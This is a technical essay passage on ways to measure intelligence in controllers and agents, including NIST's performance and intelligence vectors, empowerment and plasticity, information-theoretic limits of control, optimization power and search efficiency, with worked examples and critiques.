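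In *Classifying Intelligence in Machines*, Wilson, Marchetti and colleagues (2020) applied the scales to controllers published between 1990 and 2020. One system for entering the atmosphere of Mars gets a 3 for its environment, a 1 for its controller, and a 0 for its goals, because the user specifies the path in advance. A planetary rover gets a 1 for its environment, a 0 for its controller, and a 2 for its goals. It combines scientific data from several sources into an interest value for each point on its map and revises its destinations as new data come in. The most common combination, with 20 examples, was 1 for the environment, 1 for the controller, and 0 for the goals. None of the controllers scored above 2 for goals.

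In 2019 the group described level 4 as hypothetical, with no real examples. A year later it gave a 4 on the controller scale to two systems that build their control rules from elementary mathematical functions while running.

Wilson and colleagues treat the scales as independent, so they sensibly avoid adding the levels into a single score. The rover and the Mars system therefore have different profiles but no overall ranking. A weakness of the levels is that they describe what the designers didn't know rather than how well the controller performs. If two teams built identical controllers for identical pumps, and one team knew the pump's physics while the other guessed, the second team's controller would get the higher environment level. A controller that fails on every run could also get a high level, unless the classifier first checks that it works.

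They also restrict "intelligent control" to systems that use methods from AI and keep adapting during operation. A neural network that engineers train beforehand and then leave unchanged doesn't qualify. An adaptive controller whose rule an engineer derived by hand doesn't qualify either, even if it responds exactly like one that uses AI. A definition based on results would treat those two controllers the same.

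### Separate lists for performance and intelligence

At NIST's workshop in 2000, the organisers wanted to measure systems' performance, evaluate their intelligence and relate the two. The workshop's white paper proposed two lists of numbers. A *vector of performance* records what a system achieves, so that it can be compared with a list of targets from the system's specifications. A *vector of intelligence* records abilities and internal features that are supposed to explain that performance, such as how far ahead the system plans, how many objects it can store and how many levels of detail it uses.

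The white paper compares this with a building code. The code is meant to keep the building from collapsing, but it specifies beam thickness because an inspector can measure that beforehand.

To show why both lists might be necessary, NIST used the hotel climate system and made its task harder step by step. At first the system only has to keep temperature and humidity within set intervals. Next it has to keep guests comfortable, though nobody can write down a formula for comfort. It must learn what guests find comfortable by recording when they switch the ventilator, cooler or humidifier on and off, and the conditions at the time. If guests adjust the controls less often, the system is doing better. When several guests with different habits share the system, reducing the total number of adjustments means finding a compromise among them. Finally, the owner asks for the lowest energy use that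 keeps complaints below a limit.

In this example, which uses invented figures, a hotel compares a simple controller with one that learns, first in an ordinary week and then in a week when a conference fills the building with new guests.

| System and week | Hours outside the temperature range | Guest adjustments per day | Electricity per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | At most 5 | At most 20 | At most 500 kWh |
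| Simple, ordinary week | 2 | 12 | 470 kWh |
| Learning, ordinary week | 2 | 12 | 470 kWh |
| Simple, conference week | 9 | 45 | 560 kWh |
| Learning, conference week | 4 | 18 | 490 kWh |

In the ordinary week the two have the same vector of performance, although only one can learn. The white paper raises this case for the workshop: if performance is equal, what does a difference in intelligence imply, and is it worth money? The table suggests that the extra ability matters if it improves performance in some other week that the hotel is likely to have, and that the owner gains nothing from it if it never improves performance in any week.

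A controller's sophistication can even do harm. NIST describes an "obtuse" device that only holds a room's temperature and outperforms a sophisticated one, because the latter interferes with the humidity and looks for patterns in the user's commands when the user wants neither. The white paper recommends simple controllers for *closed* problems, where the designers can list every requirement in measurable terms, and intelligent ones for *open* problems, where new variables and rules emerge during operation.

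Counting guest adjustments has the same weakness as any measure of autonomy based on how rarely people intervene. A hotel can reduce the count to zero by removing the controls from the rooms, and guests who have given up on the system don't adjust it either. The count is informative only alongside another measure, such as complaints.

Lawrence Fogel held that performance is always relative to a judge. In the white paper, he proposed measuring intelligence by the diversity of purposes a system can achieve across a range of environments. The learning controller does better on that measure because it succeeds in both weeks. He also proposed counting the cost of performing, including research, testing, purchase and installation as well as running costs.

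Suppose the learning controller costs $20,000 more and the hotel has ten conference weeks a year. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, saving 70 kilowatt-hours a day in those weeks is worth $735 a year, so the extra cost takes about 27 years to recover. The owner should buy it only if keeping conference guests comfortable is worth much more than the electricity saved.

The white paper described its contributors as still "in limbo" about what the vector of intelligence should measure. Some of the 25 items on its sample list describe the problem rather than the system, such as the number of variables in the task. For others, a higher value isn't always better. For example, a system that follows too many associations between objects solves problems more slowly. Albus had proposed a similar "IQ vector" in the 1993 report, with dimensions such as memory size, sensor resolution and skill at planning.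 Both lists can describe a machine in detail, but neither gives the weights an engineer would need to rank machines.

### Separating the controller from its body and its task

An engineer might respond by dropping the second list and holding a contest instead. NIST listed three drawbacks of contests. Chance can decide the result of a single contest. The winner may succeed because of its body rather than its intelligence. The organisers also face a trade-off in choosing a course, because natural surroundings don't give every competitor the same problem, while artificial ones do but tend to be much easier.

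Suppose two teams enter delivery robots in a contest on a cluttered hospital ward. Controller Q operates a wheeled robot and wins with 93 of 100 deliveries completed. Controller P operates a legged robot and completes 88. The organisers then swap the two robots' controllers and also run both on a bare floor.

| Deliveries completed out of 100 | Controller P | Controller Q |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, bare floor | 99 | 99 |
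| Wheeled robot, cluttered ward | 96 | 93 |
| Legged robot, cluttered ward | 88 | 52 |

On the ward, P does better than Q in either body, though the gap of 3 deliveries in the wheeled robot could easily be chance. The contest did not show this because Q had the body that was easier to control. A test on the bare floor would not have shown it either, because both controllers nearly always complete the task there. Using identical bodies, as the white paper recommends, removes the unfair advantage but does not make the task harder. The organisers also need a body and a course that are hard enough for the weaker controller to fail often.

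Swapping controllers may not show which one is better, because engineers normally tune a controller to one body, and Q might beat P in a third robot. Neither would then be better in general, and the organisers could report only which controller did better in each body. They also need the course to be the same for everyone. The white paper suggested building richly instrumented test courses that change during the run but repeat exactly for the next competitor.

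Meystel hoped to evaluate intelligence in a way that wasn't tied to one body or task. He complained that contests among text-search programs measured how well each program searched text, but not whether he could reuse its parts to guide a vehicle. He thought that intelligence was what stays the same across applications, and that a company might one day sell it as a box to fit into any robot. As a precedent, he pointed to automatic metal-cutting machines. Forty years earlier, engineers had designed separate electrical circuits for each machine, but later one type of programmable controller could run them all.

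His correspondent Kanayama doubted it, and expected a team of robots that was good at one problem to be poor at another. His examples included clearing a minefield, serving drinks at a reception and dancing ballet. Metal-cutting machines suit a common controller because they all have to move a tool along a path. Kanayama's examples have much less in common, so the machine-tool precedent gives little reason to expect one controller to work for all of them.

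## Intelligence as a ratio of control

Kanayama doubted that any machine's ability would carry over from one task to another. An informal definition, which has no agreed author, seems to avoid tasks altogether. On this definition, a system is intelligent to the degree that its control over its environment exceeds the environment's control over it. As a fraction, the *ratio of control* is

(system's control over its environment) ÷ (environment's control over the system)

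so a ratio above 1 means that the system has the upper hand.

In *Reflections on Progress*, the novelist Aldous Huxley (1947) described a similar test for evolution, in which change counts as progressive when it leads to "increasing independence of, and control over, the environment". But he was ranking organisms by evolutionary progress, not intelligence. He also thought single-celled organisms, which depend almost totally on their environment, might outlive their more progressive rivals. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists features that published definitions commonly share, such as success at goals and adaptation to different environments, but does not include a ratio of control.

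The definition is appealing because it can rank very different things without referring to brains. Waves roll a stone along a beach, and the stone has almost no effect on the waves. A cork drifts with the current. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady when the weather changes, although anyone can still turn the dial. A person can heat the room, insulate it or move to a warmer country. The ratio therefore puts the thermostat above the stone and the cork, and the person above the thermostat.

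When a river can't move a boulder, the water has to go around it. If control only means having an effect, the boulder has a higher ratio than a swimmer whom the current carries away. Control therefore has to mean something narrower. It could mean holding a quantity near a goal value or being able to choose between different results, neither of which the boulder does.

### Holding a quantity steady

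Suppose a room's temperature has a standard deviation of 6 degrees with no control and 1.5 degrees with a thermostat. The *disturbance suppression* score is 6/1.5 = 4, which means the weather moves the temperature only a quarter as far when the thermostat is on.

If the variation is Gaussian (bell-shaped), its entropy is log₂ σ plus a constant, where σ is the standard deviation. The thermostat has therefore removed log₂ 6 − log₂ 1.5 = 2 bits of entropy.

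For a simple feedback loop, the score is the loop gain plus one. A gain of 3 gives a score of 4, and the cruise control's gain of 100 gives a score of 101, or about 6.7 bits.

But the standard deviation doesn't reflect where the temperature settles. In the next table, the goal is 65°F and the unheated room averages 45°F. The typical error is the root-mean-square distance from 65°F, which includes both the variation and any constant offset.

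| Room | Average | Standard deviation | Typical error | Score from standard deviation | Score from error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unheated | 45°F | 6.0 | 20.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Thermostat set to 65°F | 65°F | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 13.9 |
| Thermostat stuck at 85°F | 85°F | 1.5 | 20.1 | 4 | 1.04 |

The thermostat stuck at 85°F suppresses the weather's influence as well as the other one does, but it is almost useless to someone who wants 65°F. A score based on the error, the difference between the actual and desired temperatures, rates it as worse.

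The score also depends on the room. If thick walls already limit the variation to 2 degrees, the thermostat that scored 4 elsewhere may score only 2/1.5 = 1.33. Walls thick enough to reduce the variation from 6 degrees to 1.5 would also score 4, though few people would call a wall intelligent. To exclude the wall, the score would have to count only the reduction that depends on information about the disturbance.

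### Empowerment

The other approach counts the results a system can choose between. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure of this, which they defined as the capacity of the channel that runs from a system's actions to its sensors. In symbols,

empowerment = max I(A; S′)

where A is an action or a sequence of actions, S′ is what the sensors register afterwards, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions at random. Because of the maximum, empowerment measures what a system could do from its present position, whatever it actually does.

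Suppose a robot in a room of three by three cells can stay put or move one cell north, south, east or west. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it is. Each action has a definite result and the robot can sense which cell it is in, so its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach.

| Robot's position | Cells within one step | Empowerment | Cells within two steps | Empowerment |
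|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 5 | 2.32 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Middle of a side | 4 | 2.00 bits | 7 | 2.81 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

If the floor were so slippery that the robot landed in a random cell whatever it did, its empowerment would be zero. A robot that can only go left or right, and slips the wrong way one time in ten, has 0.53 bits of empowerment.

The number of steps considered can change the ranking. Suppose a doorway one cell wide joins two of these rooms. A robot in the doorway can reach 3 cells in one step, while a robot in the centre of a room can reach 5. Within four steps, the robot in the doorway can reach all 19 cells, but the one in the centre can reach only 14. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) analyse this connection between empowerment and central states that give access to many possible futures.

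A system's sensors also limit its empowerment over observations, as *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves. If the robot can sense only whether it is touching a wall, for example, its empowerment cannot exceed 1 bit, however many cells it can reach. The paper distinguishes control that passes through a change in the environment from control that a system gets by writing its own sensor readings. A thermostat that could write "65°F" into its own memory would have plenty of the second kind of control, but using it would not warm the room.

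Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment as a general-purpose utility function, not as a definition of intelligence. They wanted to save designers from writing a new function for every case.

### The environment's half of the ratio

For the denominator, one needs a matching measure of how much the environment influences the system. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, supply one. They define *plasticity* as the information that flows from a system's observations to its actions:

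plasticity = max I(O → A)

The arrow means *directed information*, which counts only the information that observations carry about the actions that follow them. The maximum is taken over any chosen set of environments, which may contain only one. Abel and colleagues prove that, for a given system and environment, the system's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the system's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity.

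Dividing empowerment by plasticity gives a ratio of control in bits, though Abel and colleagues don't propose this. They suggest that something is an agent if it has some empowerment and some plasticity.

Their proof implies that when the environment is another player, the two players' ratios are reciprocals. In their example, Alice and Bob play poker, and Alice's actions are Bob's observations. If Alice's ratio is 3, Bob's must be 1/3, so at most one of them can have a ratio above 1. Two evenly matched chess grandmasters would each score 1, and so would two evenly matched beginners, so the ratio can show which player dominates but not how well either plays.

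Abel and colleagues also prove that a system cannot maximise both quantities over the same period. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and a coin toss determines the light. The lever's control over the light increases gradually from room to room until it is complete in the rightmost one. The ratio is highest there, where the mouse can learn nothing about the coin.

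### Perceiving is a way of being influenced

A plain ratio of control favors systems that sense less, because every sensor that affects a system's actions adds to the denominator. For example, a pedestrian who sees a bus coming and steps back has let the bus influence what they do, which wouldn't have happened if they hadn't looked.

A small example shows how badly this can go. Each evening a coin toss decides whether a lamp starts on or off. Pressing a button switches the lamp from on to off or from off to on, and the goal is to have it off. One system checks the lamp and presses the button only if the lamp is on. Another ignores the lamp and tosses its own coin to decide whether to press. A third never presses the button.

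| System | Evenings with the lamp off | Lamp's influence on the action | Action's influence on the result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks first | 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 |
| Presses at random | 50% | 0 bits | 1 bit | Unlimited |
| Never presses | 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits | Undefined |

The fourth column gives the information that the action carries about the result once the lamp's starting state is known. The system that looks first scores zero, because the starting state determines its action. The only system that succeeds reliably therefore has the lowest possible score.

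Using empowerment in the numerator helps a little. The system that looks first could have left the lamp either on or off, so it has 1 bit of empowerment and a ratio of 1. But the system that presses at random also has 1 bit of empowerment if its sensors record the lamp, and its ratio is still unlimited. Abel and colleagues prove that any system that doesn't act on its observations has zero plasticity, so the furnace timer that runs regardless of the weather would score higher than every thermostat.

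This can't be fixed by building a controller that perceives less and controls more, because there is a limit on how much control a given amount of perception allows. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C)

Here ΔH(closed) is the entropy that a feedback controller removes from a system, ΔH(open) is the most that a controller could remove without observing the system, and I(X; C) is the information the controller has gathered about the system's state X. Each bit of information gathered therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy. In the proof, Touchette and Lloyd treat the controller, the controlled system and their surroundings as a closed whole with constant entropy. A feedback controller's only advantage over a blind one is the correlation between its own state and the system's, which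 the mutual information I(X; C) measures.

Their simplest example works like the lamp. A controller can leave a binary digit alone or flip it. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, neither action makes the digit any more predictable, so ΔH(open) is zero. A controller that knows the digit has gathered 1 bit of information, which it can use to remove 1 bit of entropy by always producing a 0. If the lamp had a switch with an "off" position, anyone could turn it off without looking, and ΔH(open) would be 1 bit.

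The same distinction deals with the thick wall, whose 2 bits belong to ΔH(open) because it reduces variation without observing anything. A thermostat correcting an unknown temperature needs at least 2 bits from its thermometer to reduce the standard deviation from 6 degrees to 1.5, if no fixed furnace setting would narrow the variation. Controlling a chaotic system requires a continuous supply of information. If uncertainty about the system doubles at every step whatever the controller does, the controller must gather at least 1 bit per step just to keep that uncertainty from growing.

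The machine with a two-position switch is consistent with the limit, even though one bit of observation removed 11 bits of uncertainty about the part it made. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, defines ΔH(open) as the best result that blind control could achieve from any starting distribution, not just the actual one. The machine starts with 21 bits of uncertainty, 1 about the coin and 20 about the shape of a bad part. If the coin were certain to match the switch, a fixed setting would remove 20 bits. The limit for an operator who sees the coin is therefore 20 + 1 = 21 bits, which is what the operator removes.

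The limit also rules out one natural version of the ratio, in which control is the entropy a system removes and the environment's influence is the information the system gathers. Where blind action removes no entropy, no feedback controller can have a ratio above 1, however intelligent it is. The ratio can still measure efficiency. The longer paper calls a controller optimal when each bit it gathers produces a full bit of improvement over blind control.

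Perception can also increase empowerment. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) describes a grid world in which a safe corridor leads to a dangerous open square. The square is coloured like a checkerboard, and the two colours allow different moves. An agent that commits to a sequence of moves soon loses track of which colour it is on and falls into a trap. Empowerment measured over fixed sequences is low in the square and falls as the sequences get longer, so an agent that maximises it stays in the corridor. An agent that looks before each move can cross the square.

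In general, letting a system observe between actions cannot reduce its empowerment, because it can still carry out any fixed sequence. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version of empowerment that allows such observations and adds up the information that actions carry at each step, given what has happened so far. With |A| possible actions at each step, the total over T steps is at most T log₂ |A|.

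Inverting the ratio would be no better. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) presents a method for finding behaviour that maximises plasticity. In a world with two states and two actions, the resulting agent had about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment, as measured by what it actually did. In a larger world, it had to choose between a room where it could move freely and one where every action sent it to a random cell, and it went to the random room because there was most to react to there.

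### What a system could do, believes it can do, and does

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use a maze to distinguish several kinds of empowerment. One arm of the maze ends in cheese and the other in an electric shock, and the cheese is equally likely to be in either arm. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it stays there and keeps observing the same thing whatever it does.

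At the start, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. It has three actions, but left and right both offer an even chance of cheese or shock, so it effectively chooses between the cue and a gamble. If it enters an arm, its empowerment falls to zero. If it visits the cue, each of its three actions has a different predictable result, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. The cue has then influenced the agent by 1 bit and increased its empowerment by 0.585 bits.

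These figures are *potential* empowerment, which assumes that the agent is free to choose any action. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues also distinguish the *objective* version, which uses the environment's true probabilities, from the *subjective* version, which uses the agent's beliefs. The two are equal in their maze because the agent's beliefs are correct. If the cue were broken and the agent still trusted it, the agent's subjective empowerment after visiting the cue would be 1.585 bits, but its objective empowerment would still be 1 bit.

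*Actual* empowerment accounts for the agent's preferences, which limit what it will do. A footballer can kick the ball almost anywhere, but one who wants to score has only one real option in front of an open goal. By this measure, an agent that always wants the cheese has zero empowerment throughout the maze, because it always visits the cue and then goes to the cheese. The system that looks at the lamp scored zero for the same reason. The more reliably a system pursues its goal, the less its actions vary, so actual empowerment is a poor numerator for a measure of intelligence.

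Potential empowerment has a different problem, which is that it reflects the agent's position in the maze more than the agent itself. The score falls from 1.585 bits to zero when the agent reaches the cheese, although its ability to reason has not changed. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues nevertheless describe the different scores as different degrees of agency. They would like to measure what an agent can really do, given both its mistaken beliefs and its preferences, but have no working definition of this.

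### Counting only influence on the goal

A defender of the ratio can reply to the perception objection by narrowing the denominator, so that the environment's influence counts against a system only if it affects the quantities that the system's goal is about. The bus affects what the pedestrian does, but it doesn't stop the pedestrian from getting home, so its influence wouldn't count.

Several recent papers come close to this idea. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) treats plasticity as pressure from the environment, but notes that high plasticity may reflect useful adaptation. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) distinguishes information that changes an action from information that changes what a system can accomplish, and suggests combining measures of the two in future work. Others narrow the numerator. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence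 of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) measures empowerment only over the parts of the future state that an agent seeks to control. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues propose counting only the kinds of observation that an agent has preferences about. They proposed this after noticing that in a standard version of their maze, which also reports the agent's position, every action leads to a different set of observations, so empowerment is at its maximum before the agent knows anything about the cheese.

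The reply works well for the lamp. The goal concerns only the lamp's final state. The initial coin toss completely determines that state if the system never presses the button, but has no influence on it if the system looks first. The reply also gives the right results for the pedestrian and the thermostat.

When a cat chases a mouse, the mouse largely determines where the cat runs, so the mouse would seem to control the cat if the goal quantity were the cat's position. The goal quantity has to be the distance between them instead, which the cat reduces however the mouse turns. The reply therefore requires someone to describe the goal as an error that the system tries to keep small.

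Easy goals can also inflate the ratio. Suppose a machine's goal is for Mount Everest to remain standing. The environment hardly affects this, so the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is very large. Disturbance suppression avoids the problem because it compares the outcome with what would have happened without the machine. The mountain would have stood anyway, so the machine scores 1.

Influence on the goal itself is harder to deal with. A driver might change destination at each new billboard, then steer accurately toward the shop it advertises. The steering error is always small, so the narrowed ratio is high. But advertisers control where the driver goes, and the informal definition was meant to count that kind of control.

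Adding changes of goal to the denominator would also lower the score of someone who gives up smoking after reading the medical evidence. To treat the two cases differently, a judge has to decide which influences on a person's goals are good. The narrowed ratio therefore needs a stated goal, and sometimes a judgement about that goal. It becomes a measure of success like Albus's, but expressed as suppressed disturbance instead of a probability.

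### Control and power

A second objection is that control amounts to power, which is not the same as intelligence. The examples of a hurricane, a dictator and an imprisoned genius seem to support this objection.

A hurricane can flatten a town that hardly affects it in return, but it has no control in either of the narrower senses used in the exact versions of the ratio. It has no alternative actions to choose from, so its empowerment is zero. It may keep its shape for days, but if it drifts over cold water and weakens, it doesn't steer back toward warm water to recover.

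The dictator is a more difficult case, because a dictator has goals and alternatives, and commands an army. Someone who seizes power controls far more than before but is no more intelligent. Empowerment also rises in more ordinary cases without any gain in skill. Abel and colleagues point out that a car has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one, and that a poker player with more chips has more empowerment because more bets are available.

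Conversely, an imprisoned genius has a ratio close to zero. Guards decide when the prisoner eats, sleeps and sees daylight, and the prisoner can change almost nothing outside the cell. Yet the prisoner may be working out a theorem that nobody else could prove.

A defender might attribute the dictator's control to a larger system that includes the army, the police and the civil service, and that system may well be more capable than any of its members. But this doesn't help compare the dictator with the prisoner as individuals. Dividing control by the resources it uses would remove some of the dictator's advantage. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) does this by measuring empowerment per joule.

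A better answer is to put both people in the same position, as the contest organisers did when they swapped the controllers of two robots. If each ran the country for a year, the dictator might halve the usual swings in the price of grain, while the genius might reduce them to a third. Their disturbance suppression scores would be 2 and 3, and the army could not explain the difference because each would have commanded it. Testing them both in the cell would be much less informative, since neither could control much there.

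This comparison separates ability from power, but it also makes the result depend on the task. A brilliant mathematician may manage grain supplies worse than the dictator. To use the ratio fairly, one has to choose a goal, a position and a period of time, so it isn't the task-independent measure of intelligence it seemed to be.

### Measuring the coupling between a system and its environment

Other researchers measure how closely a system and its environment are linked, without asking which of them controls the other. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, object that empowerment measures influence in only one direction. Their own measure, *bi-predictability*, is

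P = I(S, A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

where S is the information the system uses to act, A is its action, and S′ is the state that follows. The numerator is how much the state and action together reveal about what happens next. It can't be larger than H(S′), nor can it be larger than H(S) + H(A), so it is at most half their sum. P therefore lies between 0 and 0.5 for any system outside quantum physics.

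Hafez and colleagues first calculated P for 600 simulations of a double pendulum, which takes no actions. P averaged between 0.47 and 0.48, close to the maximum. They then tested 21 trained controllers for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and P averaged 0.33.

They also disturbed the robot in eight ways, for example by changing gravity or adding noise to its sensors. In 168 trials, an alarm based on P and three related quantities detected 89.3% of the disturbances, compared with 44.0% for an alarm based on the robot's reward. The typical delay was 42 time windows, compared with 184 for the reward. Part of the advantage comes from using four signals instead of one, but P alone was still much faster than the reward, at 74 windows. The detection rates exclude controllers that were unstable before the disturbance, so the figures apply only to robots that were running steadily.

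In another test, a small language model held long conversations with three larger ones while the researchers inserted contradictions, changes of topic and irrelevant remarks. The method detected all these interruptions using only the frequencies of words and word fragments. P tracked the similarity between successive texts in 29 of 34 conditions, but tracked another model's ratings of the texts' quality in only 15. This is good evidence that P can detect changes in an interaction, but not that it measures the interaction's quality.

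Hafez and colleagues conclude from their definition, not from the measurements, that current AI systems have agency but not intelligence. They require an intelligent system to monitor its own P and to change what it can sense and do when P deteriorates, and the systems they tested do neither. A system could fail this requirement and still succeed at every task it was given.

P would make a poor score for intelligence, as the pendulum's result suggests. With the lamp, the system that never presses the button has a P of 0.5, because the lamp's final state always matches its initial state. The system that presses at random has a P of 0.33. The system that looks first has a P of zero, because the lamp always ends up off and there is nothing left to predict. Good regulation lowers P because it makes different disturbances lead to the same result. A falling P may therefore mean that a system is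 losing control or gaining it, and Hafez and colleagues treat a significant change in either direction as a warning.

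## Success compared with chance and with cost

Disturbance suppression compares the result a machine achieves with what would have happened without it. Of two other numerical measures of success, one compares the result with what blind chance would achieve, and the other with the resources the system used.

### Optimization power

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a measure he called *optimization power*. It requires a set of possible outcomes, ranked from best to worst. An observer counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system reached, and calculates

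optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

Suppose a hospital delivery robot can take any of 1,024 routes and picks the fourth fastest. Four of the 1,024 routes, or 1 in 256, are at least that fast, so the robot scores 8 bits. The fastest route would have scored 10 bits and the slowest 0. The score uses Ashby's bits of selection but counts only selection toward the top of the ranking.

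A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Moving from the slowest route to the 512th adds 1 bit, and so does moving from the second-fastest to the fastest, even if the first move saves half an hour and the other saves one second.

A robot that picks its route blindly also scores above zero, averaging about 1.4 bits and scoring at least 3 bits one time in eight. A fair comparison has to subtract that average.

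Defining the set of outcomes is harder. Suppose a machine turns ten coins heads up. If an outcome is the number of heads, there are 11 possibilities and the machine scores log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. If an outcome is the whole row of coins, there are 1,024 possibilities and it scores 10 bits. Ten fair tosses produce all heads only once in 1,024 attempts on average, which may seem to favor the second score, but using those odds assumes that chance would act on the coins like fair tosses. Yudkowsky allowed for outcomes with different weights, but his formula doesn't supply the weights.

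### Search efficiency

A blind searcher may reach the same goal as an intelligent one, only much later. Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, compare what the two searches cost. They define *search efficiency* as

K = log₁₀ (average cost of a random walk ÷ average cost of the system's search)

If an animal finds water in 100 steps on average and a random walk takes 1,000,000, the ratio is 10,000 and K is 4. A K of 0 means that the animal does no better than chance, and each extra point means another tenfold reduction in steps. One point equals about 3.3 bits, so this animal's score is about 13 bits.

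Levin is a biologist at Tufts University, and the paper contributes to a dispute about whether cells and tissues without brains can be intelligent. Chis-Ciure and Levin chose chance as the benchmark because it doesn't make humans or other animals the standard. To calculate K, an investigator has to specify the possible states, the moves between them and their costs, the moves that physics rules out, what counts as success, and how far ahead the system can look. The same restrictions and costs must apply to the random walk.

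They also show that the scores of separate stages add up if the savings multiply, but often the savings don't multiply. Suppose the animal must find water and then salt, and finds each in 10 steps, while a random walk would take 1,000. K is 2 for each stage. The whole trip takes 20 steps instead of 2,000, so its K is also 2, not 4. The scores do add up for a lock with two dials of 1,000 settings each. If an expert can narrow each dial to ten settings, 100 combinations remain instead of a million, so K is 4.

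### An amoeba and a flatworm

The paper's first biological case is the amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, which follows a chemical signal to food about 100 micrometres, or ten cell lengths, away. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate how long a blind search would take by squaring the distance and dividing by a measured rate of random movement, 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute, which gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They estimate that the real cell takes about 100 seconds, so it is 150 to 200 times faster than a blind search, and K is between 2.18 and 2.30.

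The figure of 100 seconds looks too low. Elsewhere the paper states that the cell extends a foot of about 3 micrometres roughly every 15 seconds. If each extension moved the cell forward by the full 3 micrometres, the journey would take about 500 seconds and K would be about 1.5. The amoeba would still do better than chance by a factor of 30 or 40.

The blind cost is less certain. Another common formula halves it, which lowers K to between 1.88 and 2.00, and Chis-Ciure and Levin take this small change as a sign that the measure is robust. But that formula applies to a cell in a narrow channel with a wall directly behind it. If the wall is one centimetre further back, a random walker takes about 200 times as long on average, because it spends most of its time in the empty part of the channel. The real cell follows the signal and takes as long as before, so its K rises from about 2 to more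 than 4 without any change in its behaviour.

The second case is a flatworm that can regrow its head. Barium chloride destroys the heads of most worms within three days, but by day 37, worms kept in the solution have grown complete new heads that tolerate it. About 2,700 gene transcripts are present at different levels in the new heads than in normal ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that tolerance requires the right change in ten of these genes at once, which allows about 5.6 × 10²⁷ combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, they would need about 1.9 × 10²⁰ years to try them all. The worm takes 37 days, so K is about 21.

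Chis-Ciure and Levin call this a minimum, partly because their blind search is restricted in advance to 2,700 of about 138,000 transcripts. But the calculation assumes that ten genes have to change together and that only one combination works, and the experiment showed neither. Changing the first assumption gives very different results.

| Genes that must change together | Combinations | K |
|---|---|---|
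| 2 | 3.6 million | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 8.6 |
| 10 | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 21.3 |

If two genes were enough, the worm would do hardly better than chance. If ten genes were necessary but a million combinations worked, K would fall from 21 to about 15. The worm's recovery from a poison it had probably never met is impressive, but the value of 21 mostly reflects the assumption that ten genes were necessary. Evolution may also have done part of the search by linking genes so that a change in one alters many others. Ashby would have counted that as information the worm had received before the experiment began.

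Chis-Ciure and Levin anticipate much of this criticism. They ask whether a random walk for a small brain circuit should range over the strengths of its connections, the firing rates of its cells or entire sequences of nerve impulses, and note that each choice shifts K by a different amount. For them, the merit of K is that investigators must state such choices openly. They also answer the complaint that every organism obviously beats blind search. Once the advantage is expressed as a number, they argue, others can test it and find it wrong.

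This is a fair defence of using K to set out assumptions, but not of using it as a common scale for amoebas, worms and people. When two systems search the same space, the difference between their K scores doesn't depend on how long a random walk would take. If one takes 100 steps and the other 1,000, their scores differ by 1 whether a random walk takes a million steps or a billion. The random walk therefore matters only for comparisons between different problems, where an investigator has the most freedom in defining the search spaces.

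### Dividing by resources

Luke Muehlhauser, who once ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that intelligence is roughly optimization power divided by the resources used. By this measure, a chess program that searches a billion positions to find a move is less intelligent than a player who finds the same move after considering fifty.

The ratio is a poor measure when systems achieve different amounts. Suppose three planners choose from the delivery robot's 1,024 routes, and the only resource counted is the number of routes each examines.

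| Planner | Routes examined | Average optimization power | Bits per route examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the first route it draws at random | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Takes the best of 16 random routes | 16 | 4.8 | 0.30 |
| Examines every route | 1,024 | 10 | 0.01 |

The planner that doesn't compare routes has the highest ratio. Subtracting the 1.4 bits it gets by luck reduces its score to zero, but a planner that examines only three routes then scores highest, because optimization power is a logarithm. Each extra bit requires finding a route in the better half of those that remain, which takes about twice as much blind searching as the previous bit.

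A defender can fix the level of success first and then compare the resources used. If the hospital needs one of the ten fastest routes, the random planner uses few resources but is useless, so the comparison is among planners that reliably find such a route. The defender can also fix a limit on resources and compare results. Both methods give sensible answers, but a system's rank can depend on the target or limit chosen.

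### Control per joule

Counting routes ignores the physical cost of examining them. Several papers from 2026 measure resources in physical units instead. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* defines empowerment per joule as the highest value of

I(A; O) ÷ average energy cost of A

over all the ways of choosing the actions A, where O is what the system's sensors register at the end.

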